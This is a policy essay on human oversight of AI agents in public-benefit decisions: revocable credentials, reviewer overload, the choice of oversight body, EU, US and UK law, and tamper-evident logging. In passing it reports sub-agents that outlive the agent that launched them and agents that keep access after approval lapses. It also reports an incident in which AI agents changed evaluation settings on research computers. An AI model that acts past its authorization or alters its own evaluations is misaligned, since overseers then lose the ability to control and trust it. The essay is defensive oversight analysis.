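Each official, agent and vendor tool with access adds an entry to an access list, and somebody has to remove that entry when the official changes jobs or the project ends. Agents make this harder because they are easy to create and can start other agents. Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that keep running after the agent that launched them has shut down. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that outdated lists can give an agent more access than anyone intended, and that a system that checks permissions only at start-up will keep acting on an approval after it has lapsed.

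Access rights can be hard to withdraw. South and colleagues call revocation largely unsolved when agents pass access tokens along without contacting the server that issued them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposed system, VERA, that tracks who has authorized whom and keeps a shared agent's access active as long as at least one independent authorization remains valid. This avoids needless interruptions, but an overseer could withdraw one official's authorization and find the agent still working under another's.

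Bucci and Lu recommend checking authority at the moment of each action instead of relying on an earlier grant. Even then, a revocation may arrive while an action is under way. The effect of a delay depends on how many decisions an agency makes. If the example agency's decisions are spread evenly around the clock, it makes about 35 a minute, so if a revocation takes five minutes to reach every part of the system, about 174 decisions go through in that time. At an agency that makes 500 decisions a day, about two would go through.

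### The argument about scale

The claim that oversight by login weakens as decisions multiply is an argument with several steps:

1. A proper review takes a fairly fixed amount of a person's time.
2. Agencies can add reviewer time only slowly, because it costs money and new staff need training.
3. An AI system can make more decisions at little extra cost.
4. Beyond some volume, therefore, reviewers can't properly review every decision. If they must approve all of them anyway, the time per case falls.
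5. With too little time to compare a decision with the evidence, reviewers mostly approve what the system recommends.
6. A credential adds no reviewer time, so issuing more or better credentials doesn't restore the lost review.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI output in general. It claims that review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity, under three conditions: capacity grows slowly, reviewers or the organizations using the AI are accountable for errors, and an open population can easily submit more material. The last condition fits a scientific journal better than a benefits agency, which has a limited number of claimants. But an agency can make more decisions about the same claimants, for example by rechecking everyone's income monthly instead of yearly.

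Better tools could weaken step 1. If software showed the payslips beside the database entries and cut a proper review to two minutes, the 40 reviewers could handle 7,800 cases a day, nearly 16 percent. That would be a gain, but the reviewers would depend on whoever supplied the tool, and the other 84 percent of cases would still go unread.

Step 5 is the least certain. No direct test appears to have been published, though studies of other high-volume work, such as baggage screening, may come close. A direct test would give comparable reviewers the same known errors at, say, 39, 400 and 1,250 cases a day and count how many they caught. The usual evidence on automation bias comes from experiments that vary the machine's advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites one from 2020 in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer. It also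 asserts that the problem is worst at high volume, but the dermatology result doesn't establish that. Reviewers seem very likely to catch fewer errors in 19 seconds than in ten minutes, since they can't open the documents in 19 seconds. How quickly performance falls between those points is unknown, and an agency would need to know that to set a maximum load.

The argument also doesn't show that people lose all control at high volume. Bucci and Lu conclude that oversight at machine speed has to shift from reviewing individual actions to setting limits in advance and providing the means to enforce them. That is reasonable, but it doesn't assure the shop worker that anyone has looked at her payslips.

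### What stronger credentials can fix

A defender of credentials can fairly reply that oversight needs them. Without them, nobody could establish who approved a refusal, and an agency couldn't hold an official to account or exclude a faulty agent. Reid and colleagues describe cases in which investigators find the agent at fault but can't trace it to a responsible person, often because several people share one account. They recommend giving each agent a lasting identity linked to a named owner, and note that mature standards already support this. The defender can add that most of the weaknesses above come from poor credentials, which an agency can improve.

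The overseeing body could issue its own inspectors' credentials. South and colleagues recommend that services leave login decisions to a separate authorization server, and their design doesn't require the agency to run it. If the ombudsman's office ran the server for its inspectors, the agency couldn't quietly let one inspector's account lapse. The agency could still set its case system to reject logins approved by the ombudsman's server, but that would lock out every inspector at once and would be hard to present as routine maintenance.

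Short lifetimes limit the harm from stolen tokens and forgotten access. But at the example agency's average rate, a token that lasts 15 minutes still covers about 520 decisions. South and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the number of uses, so that a token could allow only 100 decisions, however fast the agent works. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a single-use credential, which a system issues only after checking the organization's current record of who may do what and the limits on single and total transactions. An agency could use such a limit to cap refusals per day. This would stop a sudden surge in wrong refusals, but not wrong refusals that stay under the cap each day. Short lifetimes can also work against inspectors. If the agency has to renew an inspector's token every hour, it can refuse every hour, so the overseeing body needs to control renewal as well.

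Some powerful actions, such as halting all payments or changing who can read the logs, should require approval from two people with separate credentials. This protects against one careless, corrupt or impersonated official. It is poorly suited to routine review. Requiring two reviewers per case would cut the example agency's 1,560 proper reviews to 780, and both reviewers would see the same misread wage on the same screen.

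An emergency account lets an overseer in when the agency's login system is down or has locked the overseer out. The overseeing body might keep a physical security key in a safe, and the server that holds the records would check the key without relying on the agency's login server. The account must also follow Bucci and Lu's rule that a system should refuse any action it can't verify, even during an outage. The rule makes sense for an agent trying to send refusals, but it would shut out an inspector when the system was failing. The emergency key gives the server another way to verify the inspector, so it doesn't have to skip the check. Because thieves would value such a key, using it should require two people and set off an alarm at both the agency and the overseeing body. Staff should also test it regularly, since an unused account can stop working without anyone noticing.

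Together these measures largely prevent an agency from withdrawing access at will. They also make it much easier to tell an agent's acts from an official's, and they reduce the damage from outdated access lists, although long chains of agents remain hard to trace and cut off. But the file that reviewers see after logging in may still be incomplete, and a "stop" command sent from an emergency account won't work if only the failed system can carry it out. The 40 reviewers also get no extra time, and no added reason to look closely at the next case when the last thousand seemed fine.

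## Choosing the overseeing body and its legal powers

An ombudsman's office that issues its own inspectors' credentials still needs a law requiring the agency to accept them, and further powers to act on what the inspectors find. The table gives the usual position of each kind of body that could hold these powers, though national laws differ.

| Body | Who appoints it | Who sets its budget | Access to data | Power to stop | Power to reverse | Speed | Expertise |
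|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside the agency | Agency head | Agency head | Direct, mostly through the system | Yes, if the head agrees | Yes, if the head agrees | Hours or days | Benefit rules and daily practice |
| Central government office | Ministers | Government | Agencies' reports | Can refuse money or approval | Rarely | Weeks | Technology and purchasing |
| Inspector general or audit office | President, government or legislature | Legislature | Wide, by law | No | No | Months | Audit |
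| Data protection or AI regulator | Government or legislature | Government, sometimes fees | Can demand it | Often | Seldom directly | Months | Data law and technology |
| Ombudsman | Government or legislature | Government or legislature | Complaints, documents on demand | Recommends only | Recommends only | Months | How services fail people |
| Tribunal | Government or a judicial commission | Government | Evidence from both sides | Rarely beyond the case | Yes, case by case | Months | Law and evidence |
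| Legislature | Voters | Legislature | Witnesses and documents | By changing law or funding | By passing a law | Months or years | General |

An oversight unit inside the agency has almost every advantage over an outside body except independence. Its staff know the benefit rules, work near the people who run the system and can correct a decision the same day. But the agency head sets their budget and may have promised ministers the savings from automation. Australia's Robodebt scheme went ahead despite early legal advice that its income averaging might be unlawful. This one case doesn't show how often internal units fail, because the schemes they quietly stop go unreported.

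A central office such as OMB can set rules for every agency and refuse to fund a system that breaks them. But it is part of a government that wants automation to succeed, and it relies mostly on what agencies choose to report.

Auditors have better access to information. American inspectors general have a legal right to their agencies' records and can subpoena records from vendors. The law bars them from running programs, so they can report a bad system but can't switch it off. Their jobs are also insecure. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, has more job security, with a 15-year term that only Congress can cut short.

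Outside the courts, regulators have the strongest power to stop a system. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a data protection authority can ban a public body from processing personal data, which would halt most benefits systems. But regulators may lack the staff to find out when to use this power. The budget of Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The commission told Parliament that this amounts to a 35 percent cut.

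Ombudsmen and tribunals hear from claimants directly, so they get evidence that hasn't passed through the system being overseen. An ombudsman can look for a pattern across complaints but can only recommend a remedy. A tribunal can cancel a decision, but the Robodebt scheme kept running despite hundreds of tribunal rulings against its decisions.

A legislature is too slow and too general to oversee the example agency directly. It can help most by writing another body's powers, term of office and funding into law, so that the government of the day can't weaken that body through a budget, as a government did to Australia's Administrative Review Council.

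### Green's case against relying on a human reviewer

Many governments don't choose an overseeing body and instead require a person to oversee each decision. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such rules can make matters worse. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 laws or bills and eight pieces of official guidance. The other ten concerned two disputed American tools: risk scores for criminal defendants, and a system that helps child welfare staff in Allegheny County decide which families to investigate.

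Green uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision. The argument therefore doesn't count against audits or appeals. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Policies allow governments to use algorithms in serious decisions on condition that a person oversees the result.
2. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them.
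3. The condition therefore leaves the algorithm's errors and biases largely in place.
4. Meeting the condition nevertheless makes the algorithm look safe to adopt, and lets agencies and vendors shift blame to front-line staff.

This is what Green means by saying that oversight rules legitimize flawed algorithms. The fourth step is the hardest to prove, because a survey of policies can show that governments treat human review as a condition for using an algorithm, but not how many would have decided against using one without that condition. If an agency would have automated its refusals anyway, even a weak reviewer might be better than none. The point about blame holds either way, because a caseworker who signs 1,250 decisions a day is easy to hold responsible.

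Green proposes *institutional oversight*, which allows both algorithms and human review but starts before an agency adopts a system. The agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in the decision at all. It may not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, suits the task badly or is untrustworthy, no matter who reviews the output. If the agency plans to rely on human reviewers, it must show evidence that they can do the job and that the algorithm improves their decisions. It then publishes the justification, and it can't start using the system until the public has had a chance to review it and a democratic process has approved it.

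Green's proposal would require the example agency to show, before the first refusal, that its reviewers catch misread payslips. At present the burden of proof is on critics to show that reviewers miss them.

*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) summarizes two later, partial replies to Green. Crootof and colleagues argued in 2023 that people in automated systems can have several roles, such as correcting errors, giving reasons, taking responsibility or slowing the process down. A caseworker who misses most errors might still explain a refusal to the shop worker, but this helps little where a policy relies on the caseworker to correct errors. Laux (2024) looks at the institution around the reviewer, including its incentives and capacity, which is closer to Green's position. Regulators have also addressed the problem, for example in the European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch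 on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025).

Democratic approval would take a lot of time. At one per working day, a legislature would need nearly two years to examine the 445 high-impact American uses. A city council with two or three such systems could easily manage, but a national government would probably have to delegate most approvals to a regulator. Approval before adoption is also weak evidence that a system is still acceptable after the vendor updates it six months later.

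### What happens after a compliance unit says yes

German officials describe this problem in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025). The paper uses interviews with six officials from six agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal) to examine whether existing oversight could cope with AI agents. The interviews could go beyond a set list of questions, and the paper groups the answers by theme.

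The officials described separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility. These units have real power, including vetoes over projects. Project teams consult them at specific points, such as when they start a project, use a new kind of data or move from a trial to wider use. After the units approve a project or change, they generally don't keep monitoring it.

At the example agency, one approval a year would cover about 12.5 million decisions over 250 working days. If the vendor changed the software that reads payslips and nobody treated the change as a new feature, the unit would have no reason to look again and so no occasion to use its veto.

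Separation also worsened relations between the compliance unit and project teams. Several interviewees called the approval process adversarial, and some said that teams cut back their plans before the unit saw them. The teams may have dropped bad ideas early, which is partly what a veto is for, but they may also have dropped useful ones or learned to describe projects in ways that avoid questions. Interviewees reported better results where compliance experts sat on a project's steering team.

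Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments using AI agents should do more of the oversight themselves, with central coordination. They concede that the technology may influence staff who both use and oversee it, so some central oversight has to remain. This seems right, although their evidence is thin. All six interviewees worked in Germany and came through a course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz coordinated. The study records how officials see their own procedures, but doesn't measure whether continuous oversight catches more errors than one-off approval.

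### What current law requires

The EU, the United States, Canada and Britain all have rules on human involvement in automated decisions. A person could satisfy most of them while working from the system's own summary and screen.

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops a high-risk system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Under the European Commission's text of Article 14, the provider must deliver a system that lets human overseers understand its limits, monitor it, remain aware of automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. The article also generally requires two people to confirm a match, but only for certain biometric identification systems.

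*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires the deployer of a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the national authority that enforces the Act. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, tell people when the system helps make decisions about them, and cooperate with the authorities.

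Neither article requires the overseer to work outside the agency or to have a source of facts outside the system. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the division of responsibility for automation bias between provider and deployer asymmetric. This division causes a practical problem at the example agency, where a vendor can put a warning about automation bias on the caseworker's screen, but only the agency can reduce the number of cases in the queue.

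These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026 because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions about eligibility for public benefits, now start on December 2, 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products such as machinery start on August 2, 2028. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030 for high-risk systems already in service that they don't substantially change, according to SAIG's timeline of the amended Act. An agency that puts its system into service before the rules start could therefore avoid them for another two years and eight months.

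The main federal rule in the United States is OMB's Memorandum M-25-21, which is an instruction to agencies rather than a statute. The memorandum, issued in April 2025, gave agencies a year to put its safeguards in place. For high-impact AI, it requires suitable human oversight, staff training and an impact assessment, along with the testing and appeals mentioned earlier. The assessment must include an independent review, but the reviewer comes from within the agency. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) notes that each agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the requirements.

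Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to new federal systems since April 2020, grades systems by their likely impact. In the 2021 version that Green surveyed, people must intervene during the process for high-risk systems, and a person must make the final decision. The directive doesn't require this person to have evidence from outside the system. It does require experts to review higher-impact systems before launch, and those experts can come from a university or another government body. Of the four sets of rules, the directive comes closest to Green's first stage, though it leaves out democratic approval.

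Britain regulates these decisions through data protection law. *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, describes the law as of January 2026. A person affected by a "solely automated" decision with legal or similarly significant effects could obtain human intervention, give their views and contest the decision. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has kept those rights but permitted solely automated decisions in more situations. It treats a decision as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the Act and the government's wider approach had "decimated people's protections", Computer Weekly reports.

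So in many cases British law requires human involvement only when someone asks for it. If the shop worker asked, the agency could give her case to a colleague of the first caseworker, who would see the same misread wage on the screen. If a caseworker had meaningfully taken part in the original refusal, these particular rights wouldn't apply.

### How Homeland Security used human review to avoid stricter rules

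The same incentive exists in the United States, because the high-impact label depends on whether a system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decided that several tools which OMB's policy presumed to be high-impact weren't, because DHS staff didn't rely fully on their output. Froude, a research analyst at Democracy Forward, a legal group that often sues the Trump administration, disputes this.

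One of Froude's examples is a border surveillance tower made by the defense company Anduril. The tower's software analyzes camera images, assesses whether an object is likely to be a person, and alerts border agents. DHS argued that the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item". Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

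DHS's point is reasonable for arrests, because an agent who reaches the spot can see whether the object is a person or a cow, and an arrest may be based on what the agent finds there. The point is much weaker for the decision to send the agent, because the agent can check an alert but not everything the tower did not flag. The memorandum's wording also supports Froude, because the test is whether the output was "a" principal basis, which allows a decision to have more than one.

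Froude's broader argument goes too far. Froude says nobody can unsee an AI system's output, so whatever the user does next depends partly on it. By that standard, weather forecasts and nearly all search results would be a principal basis for many decisions. A better test is whether the outcome would have been different without the system. An agency could check this by hiding the recommendation from caseworkers in a random sample of claims and comparing their decisions on those claims with decisions on the rest.

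DHS decided for itself whether its tools belonged in the strict category, and a benefits agency could likewise decide whether its refusals of benefits belong there. A law that leaves classification to the agency should at least let an outside body overrule the agency.

### Britain's proposal for a single regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, has proposed giving such decisions to a new body. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), followed an inquiry with more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* (Rijo, 2026), the committee made 20 recommendations, reached 39 conclusions, and noted that the public sector already uses AI to look for benefit fraud.

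The committee agrees with much of Green's criticism and says that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop isn't enough. Crick reports that the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. This goes further than the four sets of rules above because it concerns the reviewer's independence from the system. Crick, chief scientific adviser to the British department responsible for digital government but writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act in the time they have.

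The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026), recommends a single, independent, statutory body to oversee AI. The body would take complaints about AI, monitor harms, write codes of practice, set transparency requirements and punish wrongdoing. High-risk systems would need approval before use. At present, British regulators can't test AI systems before release or block them, and the government's AI Security Institute has no statutory powers.

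A single regulator would give the shop worker one place to complain. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly, and their powers are often limited to particular sectors. Ofcom, the communications regulator, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that it regulates particular uses of AI in the sectors Parliament has assigned to it. Benefit decisions have no such sector regulator.

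But the new body would also have to deal with deepfakes, facial recognition, workplace monitoring and the most powerful AI models, so it might take a long time to get to a slow rise in wrong housing benefit refusals. It would need a protected budget and probably a team that worked only on government decisions. The committee's summary also doesn't mention a power to reverse individual decisions, so claimants would still need tribunals.

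The government should have responded by November 14, 2026. It had not published a response by December 1, when campaigners and academics complained to the Prime Minister in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

### Objections to outside bodies

An agency might object that outsiders are too slow. If a regulator took six months to investigate the example agency, the system would make about 6.25 million more decisions over 125 working days. If an internal unit acted within two days, it would make only 100,000. This is a strong argument against leaving all intervention to outsiders, but a weaker one against letting them order a temporary hold, because a regulator needs less evidence to pause refusals for ten days than to condemn the system. However, if one decision in ten is a refusal, a ten-day hold leaves 50,000 people waiting for an answer, some of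 whom need a refusal before they can appeal or apply elsewhere.

Outsiders also know less about the work. An auditor who has never handled a housing claim may mistake a sensible exception for an error. The German interviews support this objection, since projects went better when compliance experts worked alongside the project team. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman's main problem in the Robodebt investigation was that the officials who knew the scheme best withheld documents. Hiring former caseworkers and seconding staff from the agency can give an outside body some of this knowledge. Secondments should be short, and nobody should examine a system they helped to build.

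The hardest objection to answer is that a second body blurs responsibility. If a regulator approves a system that later refuses thousands of eligible people, the agency can blame the approval and the regulator can blame how the agency used the system. Green's public approval stage carries the same risk, because an approval can legitimize a bad system just as a human reviewer can. The law can reduce the problem by stating that approval is no defense and that the agency answers for every decision it issues. The regulator would then answer for its own choices, such as ignoring a warning or ending a hold too soon. Courts would still have to settle some disputes about what each body knew.

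### Dividing the powers

Because no single body does well in every column of the table, the example agency's legislature would do best to split the powers. The internal unit would keep the daily reviews and the power to halt the system immediately. It is the only body quick enough to catch a fault on the day it appears, and its closeness to the staff helps it do so.

A regulator or audit office outside the agency would have the legal power to demand data from the agency and its vendors, decide whether a system belongs in the strict category, and order a temporary hold on a class of adverse decisions. The legislature would appoint its head for a fixed term and set its budget several years ahead. If the agency objected to a hold, a court could review it quickly. An existing audit office could order holds only if the legislature changed its governing law, and some auditors would refuse the role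 because they would later have to audit the results of their own orders. A regulator is probably the better choice if one already exists and has enough staff.

Tribunals would keep the power to reverse individual decisions. When a tribunal finds an agency's method unlawful, the agency would also have to either appeal within a fixed period or stop using it in all cases. Under this rule, the first Robodebt ruling against income averaging could have forced the Australian department to defend the method in open court or give it up.

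## Giving inspectors records the system cannot alter or select

A regulator with the legal power to demand an agency's data may still receive a log that omits the failure. In Humboldt County, California, the software that counted votes in the November 2008 election deleted 197 ballots from a precinct in the city of Eureka, and its audit log did not record the deletion. The county certified the results. A local transparency project discovered the loss by putting the paper ballots, which still existed, through a separate scanner. The Eureka Times Standard's *New error found in county election results* (2009) attributes the deletion to a programming error in software from Premier Elections Solutions. It also reports that the project later found that the certified results counted 57 mail ballots from a Petrolia precinct twice.

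California already had a routine check for such errors. Under the California Elections Code's *One Percent Manual Tally* (2007), officials hand-count the ballots from a random 1 percent of precincts and report any difference from the machine count. The tally includes mail ballots, so the rules didn't exclude the missing ones, but the sample was too small to be likely to include them. Humboldt County's *Election Summary Report* (2009) lists 140 precincts, so a 1 percent sample is one or two precincts and had at best a one in 70 chance of including the affected one.

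The law also adds a precinct to the tally for each contest that the random draw leaves out. Five contests covered only Eureka's 24 precincts. The extra counts could have raised the chance of catching the error to roughly one in 24, or to about one in five if officials used a different precinct for each contest, so the tally would still probably have missed it.

*Improving the Security, Transparency and Efficiency of California's 1% Manual Tally Procedures* (Hall, 2008) describes software independence, the principle that an undetected fault in the voting software must not be able to cause an undetectable change in the result. Paper ballots make this possible, but Hall points out that they don't work as an audit trail unless someone routinely examines them. A benefits agency's nearest equivalents are payslips, leases and employers' wage records, which can serve the same purpose if inspectors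 can get copies kept outside the case system.

### What the record must hold

An *independent record* is a record of decisions and evidence that the overseen system and its operators cannot alter, delete or select from. It must contain enough information about each decision for an inspector to reconstruct what happened without asking the system. The table shows what this would mean for the shop worker's refusal and who could write each part of the record.

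| Contents | In the shop worker's case | Possible writer |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | Lease and three payslips, as she uploaded them | Upload service separate from the case system |
| Model and rule version | Model release, income limit and settings that day | Release register at the overseeing body |
| What the system retrieved | Tax record, employer's wage report | Agencies that supplied the data |
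| What it excluded, and why | Third payslip, marked as a duplicate | Case system |
| Output | Refusal, with the wage and rule behind it | Case system, with a copy from the mail service |
| Human act | Caseworker's approval, the screen they saw, minutes with the file open | Login server for identity, case system for the rest |
| Time | When each step happened | Each service that took part |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar list of eight fields for AI agents. It also proposes recording which agent delegated a task to which, and using a cryptographic signature to tie each human approval to a specific action. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because the form of that reasoning varies between models and versions, and partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. An inspector loses little by this, because the payslip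 is better evidence of the shop worker's wage than the model's account of how it read the payslip.

The last column of the table matters as much as the first. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates why with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. For one email, the agent's log records that a user clicked a confirmation in the agent's own chat window, and the mail gateway's log shows that the email was delivered. But the firm's policy also requires a grant from the server that issues permissions, and that server has no record of one for this email. An auditor with only the agent's log might have accepted the click as approval.

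Zhao argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent until it specifies the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them. "A caseworker reviews every refusal" specifies none of these. An auditor could test the claim that a caseworker opened the payslips before every housing refusal in March, as version 3 of the review policy requires. One proven exception contradicts it. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every refusal, and the records must show that a caseworker opened the payslips before each one. If no exception has turned up but a necessary record is missing, the claim is undecidable and the auditor has to name the missing record, so the agency cannot treat a gap in its logs as a pass.

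Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events, but Zhao notes that it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. An agency could therefore log many events and still be unable to show that anyone opened a payslip.

### Recording what the system left out

Most logs list the evidence a system used. Because selecting the file gives a system practical power over the decision, Niu wants auditors to have a right to inspect "negative provenance", meaning what the system found but left out. With each important output, the system would produce a bundle that separates the items it used, the items it retrieved but excluded, and the passages it cut to fit the model's input limit.

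In Niu's welfare example, software assembles a case record to decide eligibility or flag possible fraud. The bundle lists which data sources and attributes the software included, which it excluded or gave less weight, and which it cut short. Each exclusion carries a standard reason code and an indication of confidence. The agency also keeps the original query, the versions of the databases searched and the thresholds applied. None of this requires access to the vendor's model, so trade secrecy is a weaker objection to it.

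At the example agency, the bundle might show that the system excluded the shop worker's third payslip as a duplicate. One such entry proves little, but if an inspector checked 1,000 refusals and found that most "duplicate" payslips came from people paid weekly, the software was probably treating similar payslips as copies. An inspector reading the final summaries one at a time would be unlikely to see that pattern.

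A weakness of the proposal is that the overseen system writes the bundle, so it can record exclusions only of documents it considered. If the software attached the payslip to a stranger's claim, the payslip was never a candidate and has no reason code. To catch such errors, the overseeing body would need to compare the bundle with a list of uploads kept by a separate service. Reason codes can also be wrong, so inspectors should open some of the excluded documents.

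### How a tamper-evident log works

Once an entry exists, it needs protection from changes by anyone, including the AI system itself. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 some of its agents changed evaluation settings on the company's research computers.

A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable, though it can't prevent them. It relies on a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a formula computes from the data. If the data changes, the hash changes too.

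1. The logging software writes an entry, such as a case number, wage and outcome.
2. It combines the entry with the hash of the previous entry and computes a new hash from both.
3. It does the same for every later entry, so each hash depends on everything before it.
4. At fixed times it sends the latest hash to another body, such as the ombudsman, which stores it.
5. An inspector later recomputes the hashes from the entries and compares the result with the ombudsman's copy.

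A toy formula shows why this works. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the monthly wage in the new entry, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder as the new hash. For the first entry, the previous hash is 0.

| Entry | Monthly wage | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,240 | 0 × 31 + 1,240 = 1,240 | 243 |
| 2 (shop worker) | 1,400 | 243 × 31 + 1,400 = 8,933 | 957 |
| 3 | 860 | 957 × 31 + 860 = 30,527 | 617 |

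The agency sends the final hash, 617, to the ombudsman. Suppose the income limit is 1,800 and a faulty rule refused the shop worker anyway. To make the refusal look correct, someone changes her wage in the log to 1,900. The second hash now comes out as 460 instead of the stored 957, which exposes the change. Someone more careful would also recompute the later hashes to make the log consistent, but it would then end in 165, which doesn't match the ombudsman's 617. Deleting the shop worker's entry would also be detected, because the log would then end in 417.

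Detecting careful tampering requires a copy lodged outside the system. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do, acknowledges that if someone with enough access rewrites its entire log, only a hash stored outside that system can reveal the change.

The toy formula is easy to cheat because a wage of 2,397 gives the same hash as 1,400. Real logs hash the whole entry instead of one number, and they use formulas such as SHA-256, which are designed to make it infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash.

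How often the agency lodges a hash also matters, because someone can rewrite any entries added to the log since the last one. If the example agency lodged a hash once a night, up to 50,000 decisions would be exposed, and lodging one every 15 minutes would reduce that to about 520.

Tamper-evident logging takes little time, storage or money. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a prototype, mostly on artificial workloads, and it detected every edit, deletion and reordering they tried, as well as attempts to show different histories to different auditors. It added 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Recording one hash per 100 events on a public blockchain cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. If each decision at the example agency produced ten events, the log would take up 256 megabytes and cost $11.50 a day. Long before AI agents existed, Crosby and Wallach reported in *Efficient Data Structures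 for Tamper-Evident Logging* a design that handled more than 1,750 events a second, while the example agency would produce about six.

A benefits agency probably doesn't need the blockchain, because a legislature can name a neutral body to hold the hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues think the blockchain makes sense mainly when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on such a body in advance.

Storing the hashes gains an ombudsman very little unless someone also checks the log against them. Crosby and Wallach assume that the party running the log is untrustworthy and that auditors check it by repeatedly demanding proof that old entries are still there and that the current log agrees with earlier versions.

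### False and missing entries

Humboldt County's audit log omitted the deleted ballots from the start, so making it tamper-evident with a chain of hashes would only have preserved the omission. Likewise, if the example agency's software misreads a wage of 1,400 as 1,900 and logs the wrong figure, the chain proves only that the entry has not changed since.

Designers of these logging systems acknowledge that an unaltered log can still be false or incomplete. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) states that lodging a hash shows that a record existed at a certain time and hasn't changed since, but not that the record is true or that the system captured everything. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, and add that once an attacker controls the computer that writes the log, no later entry can be trusted. Zhao distinguishes a log's completeness from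 its integrity, and would test completeness against a record that the agent doesn't write.

An agency's "tamper-proof audit trail" can therefore still be missing entries. To find them, the inspector needs a second record from a service that every decision has to pass through. Suppose a separate mail service prints the example agency's refusal letters. If the mail service counts 5,000 letters in a day and the case system's log contains 4,960 refusals, 40 refusals are missing from the log. The inspector should also look for logged refusals without letters, because those claimants may not know they can appeal. The method fails if the agency can send refusals by another route, such as text message, and Zhao accepts that no set of records can prove that nothing bypassed them all.

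To detect false entries, inspectors need to compare them with the original evidence. A separate upload service could store the shop worker's payslips and give her a receipt with their hashes before the case software opened them. She could then prove what she submitted and when, even if the case system lost the files. The receipt wouldn't show that the payslips were genuine, which inspectors would need to check with her employer.

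### Live copies, requests and samples

An overseeing body can obtain these records by keeping a live copy, requesting files as needed, or drawing its own samples from source data.

| Method | Cost | Privacy | Resistance to selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live copy at the overseeing body | High: storage, security and staff for all cases | Second store of data about every claimant | Strong once data arrives, weak against earlier omissions |
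| Access on request | Low until requests become frequent | Exposes only the cases in the request | Weak: the agency or vendor prepares the files |
| Samples from source data | Moderate, rising with each case | Exposes few people, but may involve their employers | Strong if the overseer draws the sample |

A live copy prevents the agency from quietly withdrawing a file after an inspector becomes interested in it. But it also gives thieves a second place to steal tax records and payslips, and lets more officials look through them. Encryption can reduce the exposure. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, each event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of 1,000 can receive three keys and read nothing else. However, the operator hands out the keys, and Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that the scheme suits a cooperative audit. If the agency is under investigation,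 a court or another third party should hold a second set of keys, because otherwise the overseeing body might have a complete copy that it can't read.

Privacy law may also require an agency to delete old personal data, which seems to conflict with a log that nobody may edit. *aiAuthZ* resolves this by erasing the encrypted contents of old entries while keeping their hashes and outcomes. Inspectors can still verify the hash chain, but they can't recover erased contents such as a payslip, so the agency shouldn't erase anything until the time for appeals and corrections has passed.

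Inspectors usually have to request records, which leaves someone else to search for the file and decide what to send. The Post Office had this problem with Fujitsu, as did the Commonwealth Ombudsman with Robodebt. Lodged hashes help somewhat. If every entry also has a sequence number, an inspector can tell that entry 4,017 is missing from a batch and that entry 4,018 matches what the agency logged in March. But the hashes don't cover emails and legal advice that never entered the log.

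Of the three methods, only sampling from source data tests whether the first entry was true. The inspector picks names from the mail service's list, gets payslips from those claimants and compares them with the log. This takes staff time. Inspectors should ask the claimant before the employer, because asking an employer for a wage record reveals that the person has claimed a benefit.

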